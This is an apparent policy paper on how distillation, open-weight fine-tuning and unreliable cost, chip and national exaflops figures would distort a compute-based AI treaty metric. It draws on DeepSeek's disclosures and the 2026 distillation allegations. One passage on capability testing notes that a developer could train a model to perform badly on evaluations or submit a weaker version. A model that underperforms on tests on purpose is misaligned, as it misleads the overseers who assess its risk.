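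Copying probabilities is also easiest when both models divide text into the same tokens. *PACED* (2026) used a teacher's full probabilities to train a student, but both models came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Y doesn't have X's probabilities and probably doesn't share its vocabulary, so it trains on text alone.

### The effect on C's total

Suppose Y pre-trains a new model with 0.8×10^26 FLOP, as much as it used last year. It then spends another 0.2×10^26 FLOP distilling X's model into it. C's total rises from 0.8×10^26 to 1.0×10^26 FLOP, less than a third of the treaty's threshold of 3.5×10^26.

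One way to express what Y gains is the training compute it would have needed to build an equally capable model without a teacher. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of capability, which is a simplification, then

equivalent compute = C_S × (C_T ÷ C_S)^g

where C_S is the compute behind the student before distillation, C_T is the compute behind the teacher, and g is the share of the gap between them that distillation closes. Here C_S is 0.8×10^26 and C_T is 4×10^26. If distillation closes half the gap, Y's model is equivalent to one that took about 1.8×10^26 FLOP. C's total has risen by 25%, but the equivalent compute of its best model has more than doubled.

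Compute metrics rest on the assumption that anyone who wants a capable model has to pay for the computation behind it. Distillation breaks this assumption. According to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*, the US National Security Agency has said that distillation could let Chinese companies narrow the gap without the computing power, electricity and research they would need to build such models independently.

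### The allegations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers accessed it through resellers.

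OpenAI complained to a committee of the US House of Representatives at about the same time. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* quotes OpenAI as saying that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had written code to obtain outputs "for distillation in programmatic ways".

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much larger counts. The table compares them with those from February.

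| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |

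These figures measure traffic, some of which was not straightforward distillation. Zhipu used most of one batch of about 3 million exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

Also in September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes the agencies' conclusion that distillation is "the critical core" of how these companies develop models.

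China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless. It said that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and that the United States was applying a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Chinese officials had taken much the same position at a July meeting with American officials, where they said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

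The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique. Anthropic also says that leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is mainly about unauthorised access, but authorisation makes no difference to a compute metric. If X had sold Y a licence to train on its answers, Y's model would gain just as much and C's total would be just as low.

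The size of the effect matters much more, and most of those who describe it have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reports that the February claims met with scepticism, partly because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The lawsuit has little bearing on whether Anthropic's counts are correct, but outsiders cannot check them.

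The papers Reuters reviewed are better evidence, because the researchers were describing their own work and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their use of American models. They show that distillation is widespread in China, but not how much of China's progress it explains. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

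There was a similar dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. American officials blamed distillation, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw no evidence for this and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

### How much the student gains

Researchers have measured the gains independently, but mostly with student models far smaller than any that would matter for a treaty. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised the score to only about 3%, so nearly all of the gain came from the steps in the worked solutions.

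On MATH, a harder set of problems, the same student's score rose from 1% to between 12% and 16%. Training on questions and answers alone brought it to 11%, so the teachers' working added at most five points. The starting scores are so low that some of the gain on both tests may come from learning how to set out an answer.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) found two limits on on-policy distillation, in which the student learns from its own attempts with the teacher's guidance. The first was what the student could already do. In all 27 groups tested, the distilled student solved fewer problems in one attempt than the original student could in many. The gains came from problems the student could already solve some of the time, so distillation made it more reliable but did little to extend what it could do. The second limit was the teacher's performance, and smaller students fell further short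 of it. Training on a teacher's own solutions might show a student methods it would never have tried, so the first limit may not apply to Y.

Distillation can also make a student model worse. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), most students improved after distillation, but on some tasks at least one did worse than before.

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to measuring g, the share of the gap that distillation closes. The students had fewer than a billion parameters and learned to summarise and classify texts. Distillation closed 92% of the gap in summary length but only 12% of the gap in faithfulness to the source. Students may therefore learn the form of a good answer much sooner than they learn to answer accurately.

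These percentages may not hold for frontier models, but they illustrate how much depends on g. If distillation closes 12% of the gap between Y's model and X's, the result is equivalent to a model that took 0.97×10^26 FLOP. C reports 1.0×10^26, so the metric does not understate the equivalent compute. If distillation closes 92% of the gap, the equivalent compute is about 3.5×10^26 FLOP, roughly the threshold for heavy duties, and the metric omits more than two-thirds of that compute.

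More worryingly, Anthropic says its own research found that a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and that the teacher's safeguards don't carry over to the student. If that is right, g could be high for the capabilities that matter most to a treaty, and Y's model could be riskier than an equally capable one from X. But Anthropic gives no figures, and Just Security, which argues for sanctions on the Chinese companies, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign gained.

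Reuters concludes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, or remove the need for advanced chips. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks distillation mainly helps with post-training, the refinement of a model after pre-training. A new flagship model still needs a large pre-training run, which accounts for 80% of C's total in the example. A country that distils therefore reports less than it should, but it can't bring its reported total close to zero if it wants a frontier model.

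### When companies block distillation

X has a commercial reason to stop Y from copying its model through distillation, whereas X would move or split a run for its own benefit and would not want to report it.

American companies have made distillation harder, and there are signs that this is slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If so, distillation had been contributing something that Z.ai couldn't quickly replace. But this claim comes from one anonymous source, and the loss of overseas computing power also threatens to delay the model further.

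Developers can also switch to another teacher model. Moonshot has reportedly started distilling Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up on extracting cyber skills from Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in that area, and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's leading model. Blocking one teacher achieves little if a similar one is available, so a treaty would need every frontier developer to guard its models about equally well.

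Technical defences have limits too. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The experiments in *The Distillation Game* suggest that this helps only partly, because student models learned less from summaries than from full reasoning but still improved. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubts that the American government's plans will frighten Chinese developers much.

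### Charging the student's state for the teacher's compute

A treaty could correct C's total by adding inherited compute, a share of the computation that went into training the teacher:

C's adjusted total = C's own training + s × teacher's training compute

If s is 25%, C inherits 1.0×10^26 FLOP from X's model, and its total becomes 2.0×10^26.

The right value of s is very hard to determine. For the adjusted total to equal the equivalent compute of Y's model, s would have to be about 20% if distillation closed half the gap and 63% if it closed 92%. If distillation closed 12% of the gap, no adjustment would be necessary. A flat share would also treat 5,000 answers from o1 the same as 151 million exchanges with Claude.

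Counting only the operations that generated the answers, as the European guidelines do for synthetic data, would avoid having to choose s but would barely change C's total. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. If X's model has 200 billion active parameters and writes 5,000 tokens per exchange (both invented figures), 151 million exchanges take about 3×10^23 FLOP. That would raise C's total from 1.0×10^26 to 1.003×10^26. The teacher's valuable knowledge comes from its training, and generating each answer takes a negligible fraction of the computation that training required.

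The treaty must also decide whether to subtract the inherited compute from A's total. Leaving it in counts part of X's run twice, but subtracting it creates a bigger problem. If s is more than 37.5%, A's total falls from 5×10^26 to below the threshold, and A leaves the heavy tier because somebody copied its most dangerous model. Consumption-based carbon accounting also moves emissions from one country's total to another's, but a country that exports steel no longer has the steel, whereas X still has its model.

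Distillation would also be hard to prove. Y has a strong incentive to deny that it used X's answers, and the best evidence is in X's own records. A's government would be asking the treaty body to impose heavier duties on a rival based on the word of a company that competes with Y. China rejected such evidence in September 2026, when no treaty duties depended on it. X would also have to disclose how much compute its model took, which many companies keep secret.

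Most students also have several teachers. If Y distils four models that each took 4×10^26 FLOP, and s is 25%, C inherits 4×10^26 FLOP, although the teachers probably taught Y's model many of the same things. Counting only the largest teacher would be more sensible. Even then, Y's model could become the teacher of a third model in B, and the treaty would have to trace X's contribution through both.

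Inherited compute could work where a developer distils under licence and both sides declare it. It is poorly suited to covert distillation, the kind a developer would use to avoid a treaty's duties.

### Measuring capability directly

A treaty body could instead test Y's finished model and base C's duties on the results. It would not have to prove where the training data came from, choose a value for s or learn how much compute X used. The tests would also detect gains from better algorithms, which compute metrics miss for similar reasons.

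The choice of tests would matter a great deal. The small summarising models nearly matched their teacher on tests of length but hardly improved on tests of faithfulness, so a body that tested only length would have overestimated how much they had learned. Developers also distil selectively. Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, so a general test could miss a model that is strong in one dangerous area. The tests would have to cover specific dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks.

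Y could game the tests by training the model to do badly on them, or by submitting a weaker version and keeping the better one. Testing also comes late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it, whereas Y can estimate its training compute in advance. Test scores don't add up to a national total in any obvious way either. Two models that can each design a virus don't make C twice as capable of it, so a national metric would probably have to use the best model in each state, or count the models that pass some level.

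Compute could still help the treaty body decide which models to test, as Heim and Koessler recommend, but the limit would have to be low. Y's model took 1.0×10^26 FLOP and would be above almost any limit. A smaller student might fall below it, even if distillation had made the student unusually capable for its size.

Testing distilled models seems clearly better than counting inherited compute. A test can misjudge how dangerous Y's model is, but inspectors can repeat and improve it, which they can't do with a negotiated share of X's compute.

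### Fine-tuning foreign open-weight models

If X published its model's parameters, Y could fine-tune that open-weight model instead of distilling it, and would start with everything the model could do. If Y spends 0.2×10^26 FLOP on fine-tuning and skips its own pre-training, C's total falls from 0.8×10^26 to 0.2×10^26, while C's best model becomes at least as capable as X's. This distortion is larger than distillation could cause, even if distillation closed the whole gap. The fine-tuning also uses only 5% of the compute in X's run, well below the one-third at which the European guidelines would normally treat Y as the provider of a new model.

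The origin of an open-weight model is much easier to establish. Y's model would have the same structure as X's and mostly similar parameters, so inspectors who could examine both would probably recognise the connection. Inherited compute therefore looks more practical here, and the natural value of s is 100%, because Y has the whole model.

But anyone in B can download the model too. If the metric assigns 4×10^26 FLOP to every state where a developer fine-tunes the model, then A, B and C all exceed the threshold, and so does any other state with one interested start-up. The metric no longer separates states that contribute a lot to global risk from those that contribute little. Testing the best model in each state leads to the same result, since they all have X's model.

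A better rule might count X's decision to publish against A, and count against C only what Y adds. The treaty body could test the model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the difference to C. It would have to test the safeguards as well as the capabilities, because Y could make the model more dangerous just by removing the safeguards, which takes very little compute.

A developer can also combine the two methods by downloading one foreign model and training it on the answers of another. *The Distillation Game* did this on a small scale by training Meta's model on answers from other companies' models. A state whose developers worked this way would need no pre-training run of its own, and its total could stay close to zero under a metric that counts only training on its territory.

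## Developers' figures for training cost and compute

The governments in the three-state example add up what their developers report, so any error in X's figure carries over into A's total. No developer has reported to a treaty body yet, but several have published what it took to train their models, usually in dollars or GPU hours. (A GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models, and a GPU hour is one GPU running for an hour.) The most famous figure is $5.6 million for DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024. The figure is probably about right for what it covers, which is much less than many readers assumed.

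### Three meanings of training cost

The narrowest definition of training cost is the rental cost of the final run, which is GPU hours multiplied by an hourly price. It excludes the cost of staff and of all earlier runs.

A broader figure for the same run includes hardware and staff, and it depends heavily on the accounting. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, that many chips would cost about $64 million. The run lasted about 57 days, so if the chips stay in use for four years, its share of the purchase price is about $2.5 million. A hundred engineers paid $300,000 a year (invented figures) would add $5 million over two months. The total is therefore about $7.5 million or $69 million, depending on whether it includes part of the chips' purchase price or all of it.

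The broadest figure is the cost of the whole research programme, including failed runs, small experiments, data and years of salaries. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that estimates for the V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. The estimates probably differ partly because they disagree on where the project begins. V3 uses two designs that DeepSeek had already tried in its previous model, V2, and there is no obvious way to divide the cost of that work between the two models.

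### DeepSeek's figures for V3 and R1

DeepSeek's own figures are rental costs. The table combines those for V3 with those for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The R1 figures became public in the version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published in the journal Nature.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
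| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, a preliminary version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, and DeepSeek describes the cluster as its own, so the $5.6 million is not an amount it paid. DeepSeek also says the V3 figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model to see how much it matters.

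The V3 figure also leaves out the training of a model in the R1 series, from which DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 during post-training. The 5,000 hours listed for post-training can't include that model's training if it took anything like R1's 147,000 hours. R1's figure in turn leaves out the training of V3, on which R1 was built, and preparatory experiments on a smaller model with older A100 chips. Any answers that DeepSeek obtained from other companies' models would add almost nothing to either figure.

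DeepSeek disclosed most of this, but news reports often omitted or misreported it. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly says that R1's $294,000 was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model. Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* attributes the $6 million to R1 and contrasts it with the billions that OpenAI has invested in its models, so it compares a rental cost with something close to a programme cost. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* gives R1's training time as 80 hours on 512 chips. That comes to only $82,000 at $2 per chip-hour, because most of the $294,000 was spent on R1-Zero.

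If a treaty required developers to report "training cost" without defining it, honest developers could report any of these figures. DeepSeek could lawfully declare $294,000 for R1 if the rule counted only the latest stage, but the figure would be twenty times larger if the base model were included.

### Estimating compute from outside

An outsider can estimate a model's training compute from its size and data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter:

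compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Using the total number of parameters by mistake would give 6×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

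The other method is the one in the European guidelines, which starts from the hardware:

compute ≈ chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

V3's pre-training took 2.664 million GPU hours, or 9.6 billion chip-seconds. If an H800 has the same rated speed as an H100, about 10^15 FLOP per second, and utilisation (the share of the rated speed that the chips reach) is 35%, the estimate is 3.4×10^24 FLOP. The 35% comes from Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, the full version of Will DePue's analysis.

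The two results are very close, but the hardware estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. It is 2.4×10^24 FLOP at 25% utilisation and 4.8×10^24 at 50%. It also depends on which of the chip's rated speeds the estimate uses. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An outsider who used the faster rating and 35% utilisation would get 6.7×10^24.

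Dollar estimates are even less reliable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3 took about 2.5 million GPU hours, 10% below DeepSeek's figure, and cost $2.9 million, 48% below. The cost gap is larger almost entirely because the estimate implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU hour, compared with DeepSeek's $2.

That estimate relied on a rule of thumb that developers train on about 20 tokens per parameter, rather than on DeepSeek's token count. The rule gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3, but it does not always work this well. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the company's next generation, V4-Pro and V4-Flash. For V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, the rule predicts 32 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reports 33 trillion. For V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, it predicts 5.7 trillion, but DeepSeek reports 32 trillion. Without DeepSeek's disclosure,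 an outsider using this rule would have underestimated V4-Flash's compute by a factor of more than five.

Agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks because, although anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model, the token count and the GPU hours both come from DeepSeek. If a developer halved both figures, the two estimates would still agree. The comparison can expose a careless or inconsistent declaration, but a developer who understands the formulas can choose false figures that agree.

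Even honest figures may leave a model's legal status unclear. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so its pre-training took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, 3% below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Any further training that counts toward the total could push it over the threshold. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one, and it isn't clear how much of that training counts. The EU's guidelines allow an error of 30%, ten times the gap between this estimate and the threshold.

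### Disputes over DeepSeek's chips

The hardware method also requires knowing which chips a developer used, and DeepSeek's account of its chips has been in dispute since R1. The company says it trained V3 and R1 on H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. American officials suspected it of having prohibited H100s. Nvidia has confirmed that it delivered the H800s before export restrictions took effect, according to The Decoder.

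DePue's analysis can't settle this older dispute. Developers fill a new model with random numbers before training, and the arrangement of those numbers depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Some of these numbers survive in the finished model, for instance in the parameters for words that never appeared in the training data. The surviving numbers in V3 match Nvidia's Hopper generation, but H800s, H100s and H200s all belong to that generation and leave the same pattern.

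The method is more informative about V4, because Blackwell chips have a different number of cores. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a Blackwell chip exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's numbers, while an H100 reproduced none. The method was also correct for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created V4's starting numbers on Blackwell chips, but weaker evidence that it also trained the model on them, since a developer can start a model on one machine and train it on another. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that anonymous senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked the results, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips by mid-November 2026.

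aicentral's *The Middle Kingdom Moves* reports that DeepSeek trained V4 on Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon, but training on Huawei chips seems unlikely. V4 came out in April, and according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips in the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest. DeepSeek did test one of its techniques on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, but a model that can run on Huawei chips was not necessarily trained on them.

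A senior American official claimed in February that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Punto Informatico's *DeepSeek ha usato le GPU Blackwell aggirando il ban* reports that the official did not explain how the government knew, and that China's foreign ministry replied that China follows chip export rules.

The type of chip a developer uses affects a compute metric whether or not anyone broke the law. A Blackwell chip is rated at more than twice the speed of an H100, so a developer that reported Blackwell hours as H800 hours would understate its compute by more than half.

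DePue also estimated how many chips each run needed. For V4-Pro his best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500, within a range of 750 to 6,000, and a Russian report on the same analysis gives 3,000. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers are not confident in these numbers. At his price of about $70,000 per chip, V4-Pro's cluster would have cost between $140 million and $175 million. Renting 2,250 such chips for two and a half months at $4 an hour (a price chosen for illustration) would cost about $16 million. Using the same method as for V3, DeepSeek could therefore publish a figure for V4-Pro that is about a tenth of the hardware cost.

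### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for both methods. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments deciding whether to fund their own models, collects the figures developers have released. The table shows four of its entries, and a dash means the guide lists no figure.

| Model | GPU hours | Chips | Training data | Dollar cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | 2.1 million (H100) | – | – | – |
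| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | – | 2,016 H800s | – | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | 258,048 (H800), reinforcement learning only | 512 H800s | 7.5 trillion tokens of continued pre-training | $0.53 million, reinforcement learning only |
| Apertus-70B (Swiss public project) | about 6 million (H200) | 4,096 H200s | about 15 trillion tokens | – |

Apertus's figures are the easiest to check. Its parameter count and number of training tokens imply 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which its reported GPU hours could produce at about 29% utilisation. Without a token count for gpt-oss, its training compute can only be estimated from hardware use. Assuming utilisation of 20% to 50% gives a range of 1.5×10^24 to 3.8×10^24 FLOP. Baidu's chip count can't be used to estimate compute without the length of the training run.

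MiniMax's dollar figure is even narrower than DeepSeek's because it covers only reinforcement learning. The reported hours equal 512 chips running for exactly 21 days, so MiniMax probably calculated them from a rounded duration rather than measuring them. That may be accurate enough for a research paper, but an inspector would want to check the figure against the logs.

Figures for the leading American models are much vaguer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training its foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but gave no details. The gpt-oss figure is for a comparatively small open-weight model, so it is little help in estimating figures for OpenAI's flagship models.

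Secrecy makes outside estimates very imprecise. Suppose X publishes nothing, and an outsider can guess the model's active parameters to within a factor of three and its training tokens to within a factor of two. The compute estimate could then be six times too high or too low, so X's run of 4×10^26 FLOP might appear as anything from 0.7×10^26 to 24×10^26. With A's other training included, the low estimate puts A well under the threshold of 3.5×10^26 and the high one puts it at seven times the threshold. Such an estimate could justify asking X for its records, but A could reasonably refuse to accept heavy duties based on it.

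### Reasons to give a low or a high figure

A low reported training cost is good advertising because it suggests that the developer's engineers are unusually good and that its low prices can last. DeepSeek's claims in January 2025 led investors around the world to sell technology shares, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. A low figure can also hide chips that a developer isn't supposed to have, because listing the hours they ran would reveal them.

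High figures, by contrast, suit a company raising billions, which needs investors to believe that frontier models are expensive and that few rivals can afford them. In mid-2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, projected that a new model could eventually cost more than $100 billion. His projection and DeepSeek's $294,000 figure for R1 could both be right, because he was predicting the cost of future frontier models, while DeepSeek was pricing the last stage of an existing one. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* nevertheless treats the R1 figure as a refutation.

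None of this shows that either company lied. Each can choose which cost to mention, so neither needs to lie to give a figure that suits it. Under a treaty, a low figure would also bring lighter duties, and a developer could give the treaty body the rental cost while telling investors the programme cost. The treaty body could compare the two, but it could not conclude anything from a large gap unless the developer also broke down its spending.

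### Dollars in a national metric

Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes legal thresholds that count operations. A national metric in dollars would instead give the same training different values in different states. X's main run needs about 222 million H100 hours, which cost $445 million at $2 an hour. The rest of A's training brings A's total to about $556 million. Suppose heavy duties start at $400 million and B's government subsidises its data centres so that an H100 costs $1.20 an hour. If X moves its run there, B's total is about $300 million, although B now hosts 4.5×10^26 FLOP of training. The subsidy could both attract the run and keep B in the light tier.

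Adjusting for each country's price level would not solve this. Chips trade on a world market while engineers' wages are largely local, so no single conversion factor suits both. A company that owns its data centres can also choose what to charge itself for computing. Export controls probably distort the comparison in the other direction, since a developer forced to buy from smugglers is likely to pay more for the same computation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed dollar threshold allows larger training runs every year.

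Dollar figures are more useful for ruling out training runs. At $2 an hour and half the rated speed, $10 million buys about 9×10^24 FLOP. A company whose audited total spending was $10 million could not have done X's run, which is 44 times larger, unless somebody gave it computing power. Programme costs also include research that the final run's FLOP leaves out, and a sharp rise in them could prompt inspectors to ask what a developer is preparing.

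For the metric, the treaty should ask developers for the quantities behind the price: the type and number of chips, the hours they ran, the model's active parameters and the number of tokens it trained on. Outsiders could test DeepSeek's figure for V3 because it published all of these, and the test did not depend on its assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

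## Governments' figures for national compute

A treaty could avoid relying on developers' figures by counting the chips in each state instead of the training runs. Governments would then have to declare their national compute stocks. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which is roughly true of a single data centre whose owner cooperates. National totals are much harder to measure and verify. China's official total rose almost ninefold in six months, probably because officials changed how they count. The United States, which has the most chips, publishes no total.

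### What governments publish

China publishes the most figures. Its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regularly announces the country's capacity for "intelligent computing", meaning computing for AI, and other official bodies also announce totals. The figures are in exaflops (here, 10^18 FLOP per second).

| End of | Exaflops | Announced by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 90 | MIIT |
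| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT |
| July 2026 | over 2,450 | National Development and Reform Commission |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | China Center for Information Industry Development |

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, report that capacity in June 2026 was 177% higher than a year earlier. ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* gives both the June figure and the July figure, which is 12% higher. Interfax's *Китай намерен вчетверо увеличить общую производительность ИИ-систем к 2030 году* reports that the total had grown by only another 6% by the end of September. Either construction slowed abruptly in August or the agencies count differently.

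The United States has no equivalent series. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) explains that private companies own most American computing infrastructure and measure it by different standards.

Other governments don't have good figures either. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) concluded that no country, including EU members and the Gulf states, had sufficient data on its AI compute. Asking companies would not quickly fill the gap, because in a survey for the blueprint only 27% of respondents said they measured their AI compute capacity, and 31% had no way of measuring it.

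The OECD has since tried to map AI compute from public information. Its *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* describes a method for counting cloud regions, the places where cloud companies rent out computing, and recording which chips each one offers. A 2023 pilot found 187 regions in 39 economies. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that only 13 OECD countries had public cloud chips suitable for training advanced models, and another four had chips suitable only for running them.

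This method can't produce a national total because cloud companies don't reveal how many chips they have. The current OECD dataset divides regions into smaller zones and ranks each zone by its best chip. A zone with a single A100 is therefore in the same top tier as a zone with 50,000 of the much faster B300s. The method also leaves out private clusters, where a developer like X might train its models.

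### The same chip at different speeds

Chips calculate much faster when they use fewer bits (binary digits) for each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, but AI training works well with 16 or even 8. The table uses the speeds in Nvidia's data sheet for the SXM version of the H100.

| Number format | One H100, trillion operations per second | 10,000 H100s, exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 0.67 |
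| 16-bit | 989 | 9.9 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 20 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3,958 | 40 |

Sparsity lets the chip skip half of the multiplications, but only if the model has zeros in the right places. A government with 10,000 H100s could truthfully declare 0.67 or 40 exaflops, depending on which line of the data sheet it used.

Dividing a 16-bit total for H100s by about 15 (989/67) converts it to a 64-bit total. CGTN (2026) gives China's total for March 2026 as 1,882 exaflops at 16-bit precision, which would be about 127 exaflops at 64-bit precision if all the chips were H100s. The actual mix of chips is different, and The Star puts the converted figure at 120 to 230 exaflops.

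The Star's headline comes from comparing the unconverted total with the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers by their 64-bit speed. The official total is more than 6,000 times the combined speed of China's machines on that list. After conversion, it is still roughly 400 to 700 times as large, because the Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit them. The list omits most AI clusters, and China has stopped submitting its best supercomputers.

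A change of format is also the most likely reason for the jump in China's official figure between 2024 and 2025. Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) quotes MIIT's total of 90 exaflops for the end of 2024, and People's Daily Online's *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* gives 788 exaflops for the end of June 2025. Yet a Chinese evaluation report cited in Associated Press of Pakistan's *China’s computing capacity projected to grow by over 40 percent annually* had already put the 2024 figure at 725.3 exaflops, eight times MIIT's total. If the two 2024 figures describe the same chips in different formats, nearly all of the official rise came from the change of format rather than from added computing power.

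A state that wanted lighter duties could benefit from making the same change in reverse. Restating the computing power of a stock of H100s at 64-bit precision instead of 16-bit lowers the total by 93%, even though all the chips stay in use.

### What counts as capacity

Some totals combine AI chips with ordinary computers. A Chinese white paper translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives a total of 135 exaflops for 2020, but AI computing made up only a little over 40% of it. Anyone who took the 135 for an AI figure would overstate China's AI capacity by more than a factor of two. The distinction matters less now that AI computing makes up most of the total. Interfax reports more than 3,100 exaflops for all computing in late 2026, of which 2,592, or about five-sixths, is for AI.

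Hardware alone doesn't always show whether it should count as AI compute. The OECD blueprint points out that data centres and supercomputers can do both AI and other work, and cites a Google finding that machine learning used less than 15% of the company's energy in 2019–21. The OECD's expert group had not managed to define a single unit covering all AI compute. A treaty could count every chip capable of AI work, but this would include chips used only for other tasks, such as weather simulation.

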